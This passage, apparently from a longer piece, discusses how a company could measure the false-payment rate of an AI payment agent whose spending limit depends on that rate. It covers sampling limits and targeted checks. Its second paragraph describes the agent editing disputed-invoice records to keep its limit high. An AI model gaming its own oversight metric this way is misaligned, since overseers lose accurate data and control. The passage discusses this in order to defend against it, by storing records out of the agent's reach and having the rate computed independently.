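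The rate is hard to measure. Checking 200 randomly chosen payments a month, at five minutes each, would take staff about 17 hours. Finding no false payments would show only that the rate was probably below about 1.5%. If one payment in 200,000 is false, staff would have to check about 600,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The company would do better to check the payments most likely to be false, such as those just under the limit or to newly added vendors, and to count losses that suppliers and auditors report.

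Tying the limit to the measured rate also creates a reason to manipulate that rate. If the agent can edit the records of disputed invoices, it can keep its limit high by removing disputes. The company therefore has to store those records where the agent can't change them, and someone outside the team that benefits from the higher limit should calculate the rate.
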